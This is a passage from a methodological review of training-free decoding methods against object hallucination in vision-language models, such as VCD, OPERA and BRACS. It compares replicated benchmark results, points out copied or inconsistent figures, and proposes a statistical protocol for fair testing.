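The table shows how many points VCD added to or took off POPE accuracy. The first three columns show Leng and colleagues' results, which used direct sampling with and without VCD. The last column comes from the supplement to *ClearSight*, which repeats the test for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding throughout. *ClearSight* proposes VAF, which strengthens attention to the image in the model's middle layers.

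| Images and POPE setting | LLaVA-1.5, original | Qwen-VL, original | InstructBLIP, original | LLaVA-1.5, greedy re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, random | +4.4 | +3.9 | +3.8 | +0.3 |
| MSCOCO, popular | +3.5 | +3.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| MSCOCO, adversarial | +1.9 | +2.0 | +3.7 | 0.0 |
| A-OKVQA, random | +2.7 | +2.6 | +3.2 | +0.1 |
| A-OKVQA, popular | +2.0 | +2.3 | +3.6 | +0.2 |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | +0.9 | +1.7 | +3.6 | −1.9 |
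| GQA, random | +2.9 | +4.6 | +4.0 | +0.6 |
| GQA, popular | +2.6 | +5.8 | +4.7 | +0.5 |
| GQA, adversarial | +1.0 | +4.6 | +4.5 | −1.1 |

For LLaVA-1.5, the average effect drops from a 2.4-point gain to a 0.1-point loss. On MSCOCO's random setting, F1 rises only from 87.4 to 87.6.

The re-run may have used a weaker form of VCD. In the random MSCOCO setting, the hit rate rose only from 81.5 to 81.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 76.3 to 84.6 in Leng and colleagues' own greedy test. A smaller α or less noise in the image could explain why VCD changed so few answers. Some rows in the table are also inconsistent. On adversarial GQA, VCD's precision of 70.2 and recall of 89.9 imply an accuracy of 75.9 per cent, but the table lists 75.2. That 0.7-point gap is larger than most of the effects in the column.

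*ClearSight* is probably not independent of Yin and colleagues' work. The supplement lists no authors, but its file name contains "Yin", and both works use a question about uncut fruits as an example. But in the twelve greedy comparisons on A-OKVQA and GQA where Yin and colleagues found only losses, *ClearSight* reports eight gains, one tie and three losses.

Three other papers tested VCD as a competitor. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *ASCD*, reproduced VCD and ICD with greedy decoding, nucleus sampling and beam search. Their own method contrasts a run that has more attention to the image with one that has less. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* proposes taking each token from the layer with the highest overall logits, usually the second-to-last. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes CIPHER, which compares hidden states for real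 and altered images and removes the directions in which they differ most.

The table compares their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the original results and those of Yin and colleagues. POPE scores are accuracies, and lower CHAIR_S scores are better.

| Source | Test | Decoder | Without VCD | With VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leng and colleagues | POPE, MSCOCO random | Direct sampling | 83.3 | 87.7 |
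| Leng and colleagues | POPE, MSCOCO random | Greedy | 87.1 | 88.5 |
| Yin and colleagues | POPE, MSCOCO random | Greedy | 87.1 | 88.6 |
| *ClearSight* | POPE, MSCOCO random | Greedy | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Leng and colleagues | POPE, GQA random | Direct sampling | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| Yin and colleagues | POPE, GQA random | Greedy | 89.4 | 88.0 |
| *ClearSight* | POPE, GQA random | Greedy | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* | POPE, GQA random | Greedy baseline, unclear for VCD | 85.8 | 81.3 |
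| Wang and colleagues | POPE, mean of three settings | Greedy | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | POPE, mean of three settings | Nucleus sampling | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | POPE, mean of three settings | Beam search | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* | CHAIR_S, 64 tokens | Greedy baseline, unclear for VCD | 17.8 | 20.6 |
| *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* | CHAIR_S, 64 tokens | Greedy baseline, unclear for VCD | 20.4 | 20.3 |
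| Wang and colleagues | CHAIR_S | Greedy | 53.2 | 56.8 |
| Wang and colleagues | CHAIR_S | Nucleus sampling | 59.0 | 59.8 |

VCD's developers and its best-known critics report almost the same gain under greedy decoding in the random MSCOCO setting, but they disagree about what it means and whether it carries over to other images.

VCD's large loss on GQA in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* may come from comparing a sampled VCD with a greedy baseline. VCD had a lower hit rate than the baseline (93.4 against 96.0 per cent) and a higher false-alarm rate (30.7 against 24.5 per cent), which is what random errors would cause. Its hit rate also varied between 93.4 and 94.3 per cent across the three settings, while the greedy baseline's stayed at 96.0. The noise that VCD adds to the image could cause such variation too, so this evidence suggests sampling but does not prove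 it.

### Where VCD and ICD did gain

Wang and colleagues found that on LLaVA-NeXT, VCD raised POPE accuracy by 0.6 to 1.8 points across all three decoders, and ICD raised it by 0.4 to 1.9. On LLaVA-1.5 and the smaller Phi2-SigLIP, VCD raised accuracy by 0.3 and 0.1 points respectively with nucleus sampling, but lowered it by about a point with the other two decoders. ICD lowered accuracy on both models under every decoder. On all three models, both methods did best relative to the baseline under nucleus sampling, the only decoder of the three that draws tokens at random.

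The gain on LLaVA-NeXT with greedy decoding can't come from removing random errors. Hit and false-alarm rates can be worked out from accuracy and F1, but only approximately, because the scores are averages over three settings. VCD raised hits from about 73 to 75 per cent and false alarms from about 4.8 to 5.7 per cent. Sensitivity (d′) was 2.27 both with and without VCD. The unmodified model answered "Yes" to only 39 per cent of the questions, so a small push towards "Yes" is enough to explain the gain.

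VCD did not have the same success on captions. Wang and colleagues tested it with nine combinations of model and decoder. It raised CHAIR_S in eight and left it unchanged in the ninth, with an average increase of 4.7 points. It improved CHAIR_I in two combinations, both with nucleus sampling. ICD lowered CHAIR_S in four combinations, by at most 2.2 points, and raised it by 9.0 points in one.

Wang and colleagues overstate the case against ICD when they write that VCD and ICD consistently degrade performance on general visual questions. In their own table, ICD raises the score on MM-Vet from 31.2 to 33.2 and on MMMU from 0.342 to 0.360. Their own method scores lower than ICD on MMMU, at 0.348.

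The other two papers report isolated gains for VCD. In *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, VCD lowered MiniGPT-4's CHAIR_S to 29.0, from 32.4 with greedy decoding, but CHAIR_I was slightly worse and the standard deviation over three runs was 2.8. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* includes 122 questions from MMVP, which pairs images that a common image encoder confuses. VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's correct answers from 70 to 74 and its yes-rate from 83 to 86 per cent, but reduced InstructBLIP's correct answers by 14.

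### OPERA against beam search

OPERA builds on beam search, so the table lists its CHAIR_S gain over both greedy decoding and beam search. OPERA's developers reported the first two rows. The other three come from *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, which used 500 MSCOCO images and averaged three runs.

| Model and token limit | Greedy | Beam search | OPERA | Gain over greedy | Gain over beam search |
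|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 512 (original) | 45.0 | 48.8 | 44.6 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 64 (original) | 20.6 | 18.8 | 14.2 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 64 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 17.5 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| MiniGPT-4, 64 | 32.4 | 30.1 | 29.7 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl2, 64 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 20.1 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

In the later test, OPERA gains an average of 2.8 points over greedy decoding but only 0.9 over beam search, so two thirds of its apparent advantage comes from beam search. On LLaVA-1.5, its gain over beam search is 2.0 points, down from 4.6 in the original test. Even that gain is uncertain, because the beam-search score has a standard deviation of 2.3. At the same token limit, the greedy and beam-search scores for LLaVA-1.5 are close to the original ones, so the gain shrank almost entirely because OPERA itself scored worse.

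The same paper used Offline POPE, which has the model write a caption and then checks whether the caption mentions the objects in POPE's questions. OPERA was 0.1 to 1.3 points less accurate than beam search on all three models. It was also slower, processing 0.10 images per second, compared with 0.55 for beam search and 0.70 for greedy decoding.

CIPHER's own result needs the same correction. The paper highlights a 7.35-point lead over greedy decoding, but CIPHER decodes with a beam of three, and beam search alone provides 0.9 points of that lead. The paper also lists CIPHER's speed as 0.70 images per second, faster than plain beam search. Since CIPHER adds work to each step, the speed test probably used a different decoder from the CHAIR test.

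In one re-test, OPERA clearly improved LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on yes/no questions from GQA, according to the conference poster for *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*.

| POPE setting | Greedy accuracy | OPERA accuracy | Greedy yes-rate | OPERA yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.8 | 88.6 | 60.2 | 54.4 |
| Popular | 74.7 | 79.8 | 71.3 | 63.1 |
| Adversarial | 69.4 | 75.0 | 76.6 | 67.9 |

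The model answered "Yes" too often here, and OPERA made it answer "No" more often. The hit rate fell from 96.0 to 92.9 per cent in every setting, while false alarms fell by 9 to 14 points. Sensitivity rose by only 0.03 to 0.08, which a shift of threshold alone can produce in this calculation. The poster has no beam-search baseline, so OPERA may not have caused even the shift towards "No".

### CONCOR's multiple-choice test

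*CONCOR* tries to test the contrast itself, without the plausibility constraint or the effects of earlier text. The model gets an image and a list of five objects, and answers with the letter of the one that is visible. The main test uses 2,000 MSCOCO images, each with one listed object present and four absent. Of the absent objects, one often appears with something in the image, one suits the scene as a whole, one does not suit it, and one is random. Because the model answers with a letter, a general push towards "Yes" can't raise its score.

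Its main measure, the Contrastive Grounding Margin (CGM), uses the same adjustment d as Bendre and colleagues' analysis of individual tokens. CGM is the adjustment for the object that is present minus the average adjustment for the absent ones:

CGM = d(present) − mean d(absent)

A positive CGM means the contrast favours the right answer. If the right answer gains 0.5 and the wrong ones gain 0.2 on average, CGM is 0.3. *CONCOR* averages the adjustments over five orders of the options, so a model's bias towards a particular letter doesn't affect CGM. For accuracy, it counts a question as correct if the model answers correctly in at least three of the five orders. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

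| Method | Mean CGM | Questions with positive CGM | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 62 | 100 | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 135 | 8 | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 288 | 81 | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 255 | 15 | 83.1% | 87.2% |

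These results support the critics on VCD but not on contrastive decoding as a whole. *CONCOR* repeated the test on four models, both with one correct answer per question and with several. SID and AvisC beat the baseline in all eight cases, ICD in four, and VCD in none. The four methods also ranked in the same order by CGM on smaller samples from two other image collections, Open Images and Objects365, and when *CONCOR* deleted 10 or 20 per cent of the object labels to imitate gaps in the annotations.

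The measurements also agree with those of Bendre and colleagues, who studied LLaVA-1.5-7B with different tests. Both studies found that VCD's adjustment favours neither real nor hallucinated objects, that ICD's adjustment is small but in the right direction on direct questions, and that SID's is larger and often helpful. This agreement is more convincing than agreement on final scores because the adjustments don't depend on how the decoder then picks a token.

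However, a positive CGM is weaker evidence of a benefit than it appears. If the normal run already favours the right object by 3 and the impaired run favours no object, CGM is 3, even though the contrast only strengthens a preference the model already had. CGM measures how much the impairment reduces the model's ability to recognise the object. The errors that the contrast corrects would be better evidence, but all of *CONCOR*'s runs sample at temperature 1, and greedy decoding alone might correct many of the same errors.

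The letter format may also have inflated the accuracy gains. If the model favours the letter A in both runs, subtraction removes some of that bias, and the model can score higher without recognising more objects. Without contrast, InstructBLIP-13B scored 21.8 per cent, compared with 87.2 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which suggests that InstructBLIP-13B had trouble with the format as well as the images.

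The ranking does not carry over to captions. On AMBER, again with sampling, the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Method | Responses with a hallucination | Cover (object recall) |
|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 46.4% | 50.7% |
| VCD | 46.4% | 51.5% |
| ICD | 40.2% | 51.5% |
| SID | 39.0% | 52.2% |
| AvisC | 48.0% | 52.3% |

SID and ICD reduced hallucination without losing recall, the best re-test result for either method. The SID result agrees with Bendre and colleagues' finding that SID improved sampled captions from the same model. The SID and ICD results do not show that either method beats greedy decoding, because Fazli and colleagues' greedy baseline on AMBER had hallucinations in only 31.3 per cent of responses. AvisC ranked first on *CONCOR*'s own questions but last on captions.

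*CONCOR* points to the text that the methods write between objects as the cause. To test whether such text matters, it gave the model two openings for the same caption, one plain and one full of colours and adjectives but with no additional objects. It then compared 120 pairs of continuations, each pair cut to the same length. After the descriptive opening, the model named 195 objects instead of 135, and the share of continuations with a hallucination rose from 20.0 to 31.7 per cent. CHAIR_I, the share of named objects that are hallucinated, hardly changed, going from 23.7 to 24.1 per cent. The model named more objects in the same space but was about as reliable on each one.

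### Why the re-runs differ

The studies differ most in their results for the unmodified model. The table gives accuracy, then yes-rate, for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on GQA. The yes-rates for *ClearSight* are calculated from its precision and recall.

| Source | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 89.4 / 45.5 | 80.9 / 53.9 |
| *ClearSight* | 88.0 / 51.3 | 76.3 / 63.2 |
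| *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* | 85.8 / 60.2 | 69.4 / 76.6 |

In the adversarial setting, accuracy varies by 11.5 points, about twice OPERA's largest gain on the same images. The wording of the question may be one cause, since *ClearSight* adds "Please just answer yes or no" and the others may not. The baseline's bias affects which methods look good. A method that pushes answers towards "No", as OPERA did on GQA, has much more to correct in the last row than in the first.

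Implementations of the same method also vary. For VCD, Leng and colleagues added noise in 999 steps for POPE and 500 for MME, while *CONCOR* used 500 for both POPE and its own questions. More of the image survives at 500 steps, which may be why VCD raised the yes-rate by only 2.3 points in *CONCOR*'s POPE test, compared with 7 to 10 points on MSCOCO in Yin and colleagues' greedy test. The weaker noise may also have contributed to VCD's CGM of nearly zero, because an impaired run that still recognises the object differs little from the normal run.

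For LLaVA-1.5, *CONCOR* replaced the system prompt (the general instructions at the start of the conversation) with ICD's misleading role description, whereas ICD's developers put the description before the user's request. For InstructBLIP, *CONCOR* gave the description only to the module that extracts image features. It also replaced ICD's original formula with the one that includes the factor (1 + α), a change that matters under sampling. Missing code can prevent a comparison, as it did for PAI on InstructBLIP in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation*.

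Tuning usually favours the new method. CIPHER sets the number of directions to remove separately for each model (8, 64 or 32) and tries several values for LLaVA on the CHAIR benchmark itself. VCD normally runs with its published settings, even on models its developers never tested. Retuning VCD may not matter much for LLaVA-1.5. When Leng and colleagues varied its α setting between 0.25 and 1 on MME, the perception score stayed between 1,313 and 1,341, well within the variation between runs.

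Papers that propose new methods can also check older methods more strictly than their own. Energy-guided decoding lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_S from 17.8 to 12.2 but raised its CHAIR_I from 5.4 to 9.4. If each faulty caption contains exactly one hallucinated mention, the average number of objects named per caption fell from 3.3 (0.178 / 0.054) to 1.3 (0.122 / 0.094). The paper suggests that CHAIR_I got worse because training directly supervises only the last layer, but it does not consider that CHAIR_S may have fallen because the captions named fewer objects.

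Some tables mix decoders on purpose. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) follows the original papers and runs VCD with nucleus sampling, OPERA with beam search and PAI with greedy decoding. This uses the decoder each method's developers chose, but any comparison between the methods also compares their decoders.

### Copied numbers

Several results that look like replications come from the same experiment. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) lists the same CHAIR scores for beam search and OPERA as *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, on the same three models, with the same standard deviations. The beam-search scores appear again in *Test-Time Hallucination Control in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). Independent random samples of 500 images would not give identical results to two decimal places, so at least two of the three papers must have copied the beam-search scores, and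 all three may have taken them from an earlier source.

Copying saves computing time and is harmless if the set-up is identical and the paper names its source. But it also repeats any mistake in the original run, and a new method may be compared with a baseline that was run on different images or with a different prompt. These three papers all report the same beam-search experiment, so they are not separate confirmations of its result.

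The original VCD paper also contains duplicated results. Leng and colleagues test InstructBLIP with 7 and with 13 billion parameters. The two models' scores differ without VCD, but with it their accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are identical in all three MSCOCO settings, including the standard deviations. The paper probably lists one model's scores for both, so the reported gain for one of the two is wrong, and the tables don't show which.

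## What would a fair test have to control?

Chance alone can produce differences as large as many of the gains that developers report. Most CHAIR tests use 500 images. If half of the captions contain a hallucination, the standard error of CHAIR_S is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022

or 2.2 points. The difference between two independent runs varies more, because both scores contain an error. Its standard error is √2 × 2.2 = 3.2 points, which gives a 95 per cent margin of about 6 points in either direction. At a CHAIR_S of 20 per cent, the margin is still 5 points. Halving it takes four times as many images.

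### Comparing captions of the same image

The margin of error shrinks if both methods describe the same images. A cluttered kitchen tends to cause mistakes with any decoder, and a photograph of a single giraffe seldom does. If the methods run on different images, one may get more of the difficult ones. Using the same images largely cancels this source of error.

Suppose the baseline hallucinates in 250 of 500 captions and a new method in 225.

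| | Method hallucinates | Method does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline hallucinates | 190 | 60 | 250 |
| Baseline does not | 35 | 215 | 250 |
| Total | 225 | 275 | 500 |

Only the images on which the two captions differ tell the methods apart. Let b be the number of images that the method improves (60), c the number that it makes worse (35) and n the number of images. Then

difference = (b − c) / n = 5.0 points

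standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = 1.9 points

The 95 per cent interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points, so the gain is probably real. Two independent runs with the same totals would give an interval from −1.2 to 11.2, which includes zero. If a paper reports only the two percentages, readers can calculate only the wider interval, even if both runs used the same images. Publishing b and c would fix this for CHAIR_S.

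Pairing helps less when the decoder samples. Two random draws from the same unmodified model can differ on many images, and each such image adds to b or c.

CHAIR_I and object recall need another approach, because one caption contributes several mentions and these are not independent. A caption that invents a chair may mention it three times, for example. The bootstrap handles this by treating the image as the unit. A tester draws 500 images at random from the 500 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The tester keeps both methods' captions for each image drawn, recomputes the scores and their difference, and repeats the process several thousand times. The interval is the range that covers the middle 95 per cent of the differences.

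Testing a second sample of images is a cruder check. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* proposes BRACS, which adjusts the model's hidden states when attention to the image falls below a threshold. With greedy decoding, BRACS lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S from 47.8 to 40.0 on one set of 500 images. In a side experiment on a separate set, it lowered CHAIR_S from 47.4 to 39.6. The gain was 7.8 points both times, more than the margin for independent runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

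### Questions that share an image

POPE's 3,000 questions per setting look like a much larger sample. At an accuracy of 85 per cent, 3,000 independent questions would give a standard error of 0.65 points. But POPE asks six questions about each image, and a dark or crowded photograph can make several of them hard. If ρ is the correlation between correct answers about the same image, the variance grows by the factor

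1 + (6 − 1) × ρ

A correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard error to 0.8 points, and one of 0.3 would raise it to 1.0. The bootstrap also works here if it resamples whole images, keeping all six questions for each one.

The three POPE settings also share the same 1,500 questions about present objects, so the 9,000 answers cover at most 6,000 different questions. A method that makes the model answer "Yes" more often will gain the same correct answers in all three settings, so improvements in all three are not independent confirmations that the method works.

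MME scores are even more fragile. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) used the four MME categories that concern hallucination, each with 60 questions, two for each of 30 images. A category's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, for a maximum of 200. A single changed answer can therefore move the score by 5 points, 1.7 for the question and 3.3 for the image.

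### Random seeds and tuned settings

A random seed fixes the draws a sampling decoder makes. For questions about position, Chen and colleagues report an average score of 104.5 for unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a standard deviation of 41.4 over three seeds. Their method scored 138.3. The baseline's average has a standard error of about 24 points, so three seeds are too few to establish the 34-point gain.

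Running more seeds reduces only the error from random draws. Suppose half the variance in CHAIR_S comes from the draws and half from the choice of images. Averaging three seeds on the same 500 images lowers the standard error from 2.2 to 1.8 points, and no number of seeds can lower it below 1.6. The spread between seeds therefore understates the uncertainty about how the method would do on new images.

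Tuning on the test images adds a bias that does not show up when the test is rerun with different seeds or bootstrapped. If a developer tries nine equally good settings and the errors in their scores are independent, the best-scoring one will on average look 1.5 standard errors better than it is. On CHAIR_S with 500 images, that is about 3 points. The real bias is usually smaller, because settings tested on the same images tend to make the same errors.

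BRACS selected its settings on POPE's adversarial questions and then reported results on the same questions. Accuracy rose from 83.57 per cent with plain greedy decoding to 83.67 per cent, a gain of three questions out of 3,000. Accuracy was below the greedy baseline when the threshold was one step lower (83.23 per cent) or one step higher (81.23 per cent). The CHAIR gain is better evidence because BRACS kept the same settings for captions.

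When researchers publish results for every setting they tried, readers can judge the bias from tuning on the test benchmark. Ha, Baek and So (2026) tuned the method in *First Logit Boosting* on AMBER and also used AMBER as a main test. They report all nine combinations of two settings, scored by the average of Cover and the percentage of correct mentions. LLaVA-1.5 scored between 71.2 and 72.3 with the method and about 69.3 without it. Even the worst combination beat the baseline, so tuning cannot explain the whole gain.

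### A protocol

A tester should first choose the settings of every method, old and new, on images outside the test. Every reported difference should have an interval from the bootstrap by image. The comparisons can then follow in this order:

1. Run the unmodified model with greedy decoding and with beam search, and use the better of the two as the baseline. Direct sampling adds random errors that almost any method can remove.
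2. If the method samples, run the same sampler with the plausibility constraint alone. The constraint removes many random errors without any new information about the image.
3. Replace the method's signal with a sham, such as noise of the same size or a constant push towards "Yes". If the sham does as well, the gain does not depend on the signal.
4. On yes/no questions, report the yes-rate with hits and false alarms. Accuracy can rise while hallucinations become more frequent.
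5. Compare captions at matched length, and include the unmodified model with an instruction to write equally short captions. Each added object is another chance to be wrong.
6. Report object recall beside CHAIR. A model can avoid errors by leaving out objects that are there.
7. Add a test of a different kind, such as captions for a method developed on yes/no questions. A gain on one often fails to carry over to the other.
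8. Run every older method in the same code base, with the same images, prompts and token cap. Scores for the same unmodified model differ between papers by more than most methods gain.

The first two steps need only the unmodified model, so a developer can do them before building anything. The noise control requires one more run. Matching caption length takes the most judgement.

### Four training-free papers from 2026

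One of the papers audited here proposes BRACS. A second, by Chen and colleagues, proposes a masking method, a version of VCD that hides the most prominent parts of the image instead of adding noise. The third, by Ha and colleagues, proposes first logit boosting (FLB), which stores the logits from the first step of a caption and adds a growing share of them, up to 0.3 times their value, at every later step. Ha and colleagues reason that the model relies most on the image at the start. The fourth, *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026), subtracts two impaired runs at once. One lacks most of the image tokens, and the other lacks the whole image and the most important words of the text so far.

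| Control | FLB | BRACS | CRoPS | Masking method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline decoder | Sampling, greedy in the supplement | Greedy, nucleus sampling, beam search | Nucleus sampling, beam search in one table | Called "regular" |
| Token cap for captions | Not stated | 140 | Not stated | No caption scores |
| Caption length | Yes | No | In a chart | No caption scores |
| Object recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | No caption scores |
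| Yes-rate | No | No | No | No, but precision and recall given |
| Intervals or spreads | Spread over three runs | None for the main results | None, average of three seeds | Spread over three seeds, MME only |
| Older methods | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run |

Object recall and re-run baselines are the common controls in these four papers, and three of the four also test both captions and yes/no questions. None reports a yes-rate, an interval for the difference between two methods, or a comparison at matched caption length. Only one tests the plausibility constraint alone. The four papers are not a random sample and are far too few to show how common each control is in the field.

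#### Baselines and shams

Sampling still inflates the headline gains. When responses were sampled on AMBER, FLB cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses containing a hallucination from 48.9 to 31.6 per cent, but greedy decoding without FLB achieved 32.4 per cent. Adding FLB to greedy decoding lowered the share to 25.2 per cent, a reduction less than half as large as the headline gain. It also lowered Cover, which measures recall, from 50.5 to 48.8.

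The other two captioning papers show the same effect. BRACS's advertised gain of 9.4 points on CHAIR_S was measured with nucleus sampling, where it scored 47.2. The unmodified model scored 47.8 with greedy decoding. CRoPS lowered CHAIR_S from 57.0 to 39.5, but beam search alone lowered it to 50.7, more than a third of that reduction. CRoPS reports the beam search score only in a table about speed and has no greedy baseline.

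Ha and colleagues rightly tested the constraint alone on POPE and MME. On POPE's random setting, it raised accuracy from 82.9 to 84.6 per cent. Adding FLB changed nothing there, in POPE's other two settings, or on MME. This is expected, because FLB has almost no effect on a one-word answer. Without the control, the 1.7-point gain would have looked like a success for FLB.

They did not run the constraint alone on captions, but in another experiment they limited the boost to the word "The". This works much like a sham treatment because "The" names no object.

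| Version | Responses with a hallucination | Cover |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 48.8% | 49.6% |
| Boost for nouns only | 41.1% | 50.3% |
| Boost for "The" only | 29.9% | 50.6% |
| Full FLB | 30.7% | 50.3% |

Boosting "The" worked as well as the full method, so stored evidence about the objects in the image cannot be the main reason for FLB's gain. Ha and colleagues suggest that a sentence starting with "The" tends to refer back to an object already named. The share of sentences starting this way rose from 67 to 89 per cent. Some of the gain probably comes from the plausibility constraint, which the baseline lacks. The method may still be useful, since Cover and caption length hardly changed, but it seems to work mostly by changing how the model writes.

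Anand and colleagues ran a control that supported their method. For the impaired run without an image, they removed either the most important words or the same number of words at random. CHAIR_S was 43.2 when they removed the important words and 50.7 when they removed random ones, so the choice of words matters. Recall was also 3 points lower when they removed the important words, which may account for a small part of the difference.

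#### What the missing yes-rates conceal

Readers can often recover a yes-rate that a paper leaves out. If half of the questions concern present objects, accuracy and F1 together determine the hit rate:

H = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (1 − F1)

The false-alarm rate then follows from accuracy. In POPE's popular setting, BRACS raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 85.5 to 87.1 per cent. The formula implies that the hit rate rose from 75.2 to 85.6 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 4.2 to 11.4 per cent. The yes-rate rose from 39.7 to 48.5 per cent, and sensitivity (d′) fell from 2.41 to 2.27. BRACS therefore improved accuracy while more than doubling the number of hallucinated answers, as VCD does.

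The same calculation reveals an inconsistency in the BRACS results. With greedy decoding, a method's hit rate should be the same in all three settings, because they use the same questions about objects that are in the image. For the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 and the four older methods, the popular and adversarial hit rates agree to within 0.3 points. For BRACS they are 85.6 and 79.9 per cent. The paper reports using one configuration for every benchmark, so either the configuration in fact changed between runs or one of the rows contains an error.

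CRoPS had a more favourable result in the random setting, where it lowered LLaVA-1.5's false-alarm rate by about 5 points and its hit rate by only about 1. As with AvisC, only a comparison with greedy decoding could show whether this reflects better recognition.

#### Recall, length and copied scores

A result for an older method shows most clearly why reporting recall matters. Anand and colleagues ran the attention method from *ClearSight* on Qwen2-VL, where it cut CHAIR_S from 33.2 to 13.5. On that measure alone, it would rank first in their table by a wide margin. But recall fell from 68.1 to 38.2 per cent, and CHAIR_I rose from 8.0 to 8.7. The captions had fewer errors mainly because they named far fewer objects.

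BRACS uses recall to rule out shorter captions as the cause of its gain, and recall stayed within 2 points of the baseline in all six comparisons. This is good evidence against a large loss of content, but it does not replace a length count, because a caption can lose its last sentence, the one most likely to contain a hallucination, and keep nearly all of its correct objects. FLB rules out a length effect more directly, since its captions averaged 78.6 words, compared with 79.6 for the baseline.

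Not every paper outside this group re-runs older methods. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models without Performance Degradation*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose MPD, which edits some of the model's weights before use. With a cap of 64 tokens, they report a CHAIR_S of 12.8 for LLaVA-1.5 with MPD, compared with 20.4 for greedy decoding. Their scores for greedy decoding and OPERA on three models match those in *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals*, which is another sign of copying. If MPD's developers copied the scores, its 7.6-point lead comes from comparing two different experiments.

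Another table in Zhu and colleagues' paper, which covers HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and misleading questions, appears to contain a copying error. The scores for mPLUG-Owl2 with MPD are identical to those for MiniGPT-4 with MPD on all five measures, and well below those for unmodified mPLUG-Owl2. The text nevertheless claims an improvement on every model. Publishing the models' answers along with the scores would let readers find and correct such errors.
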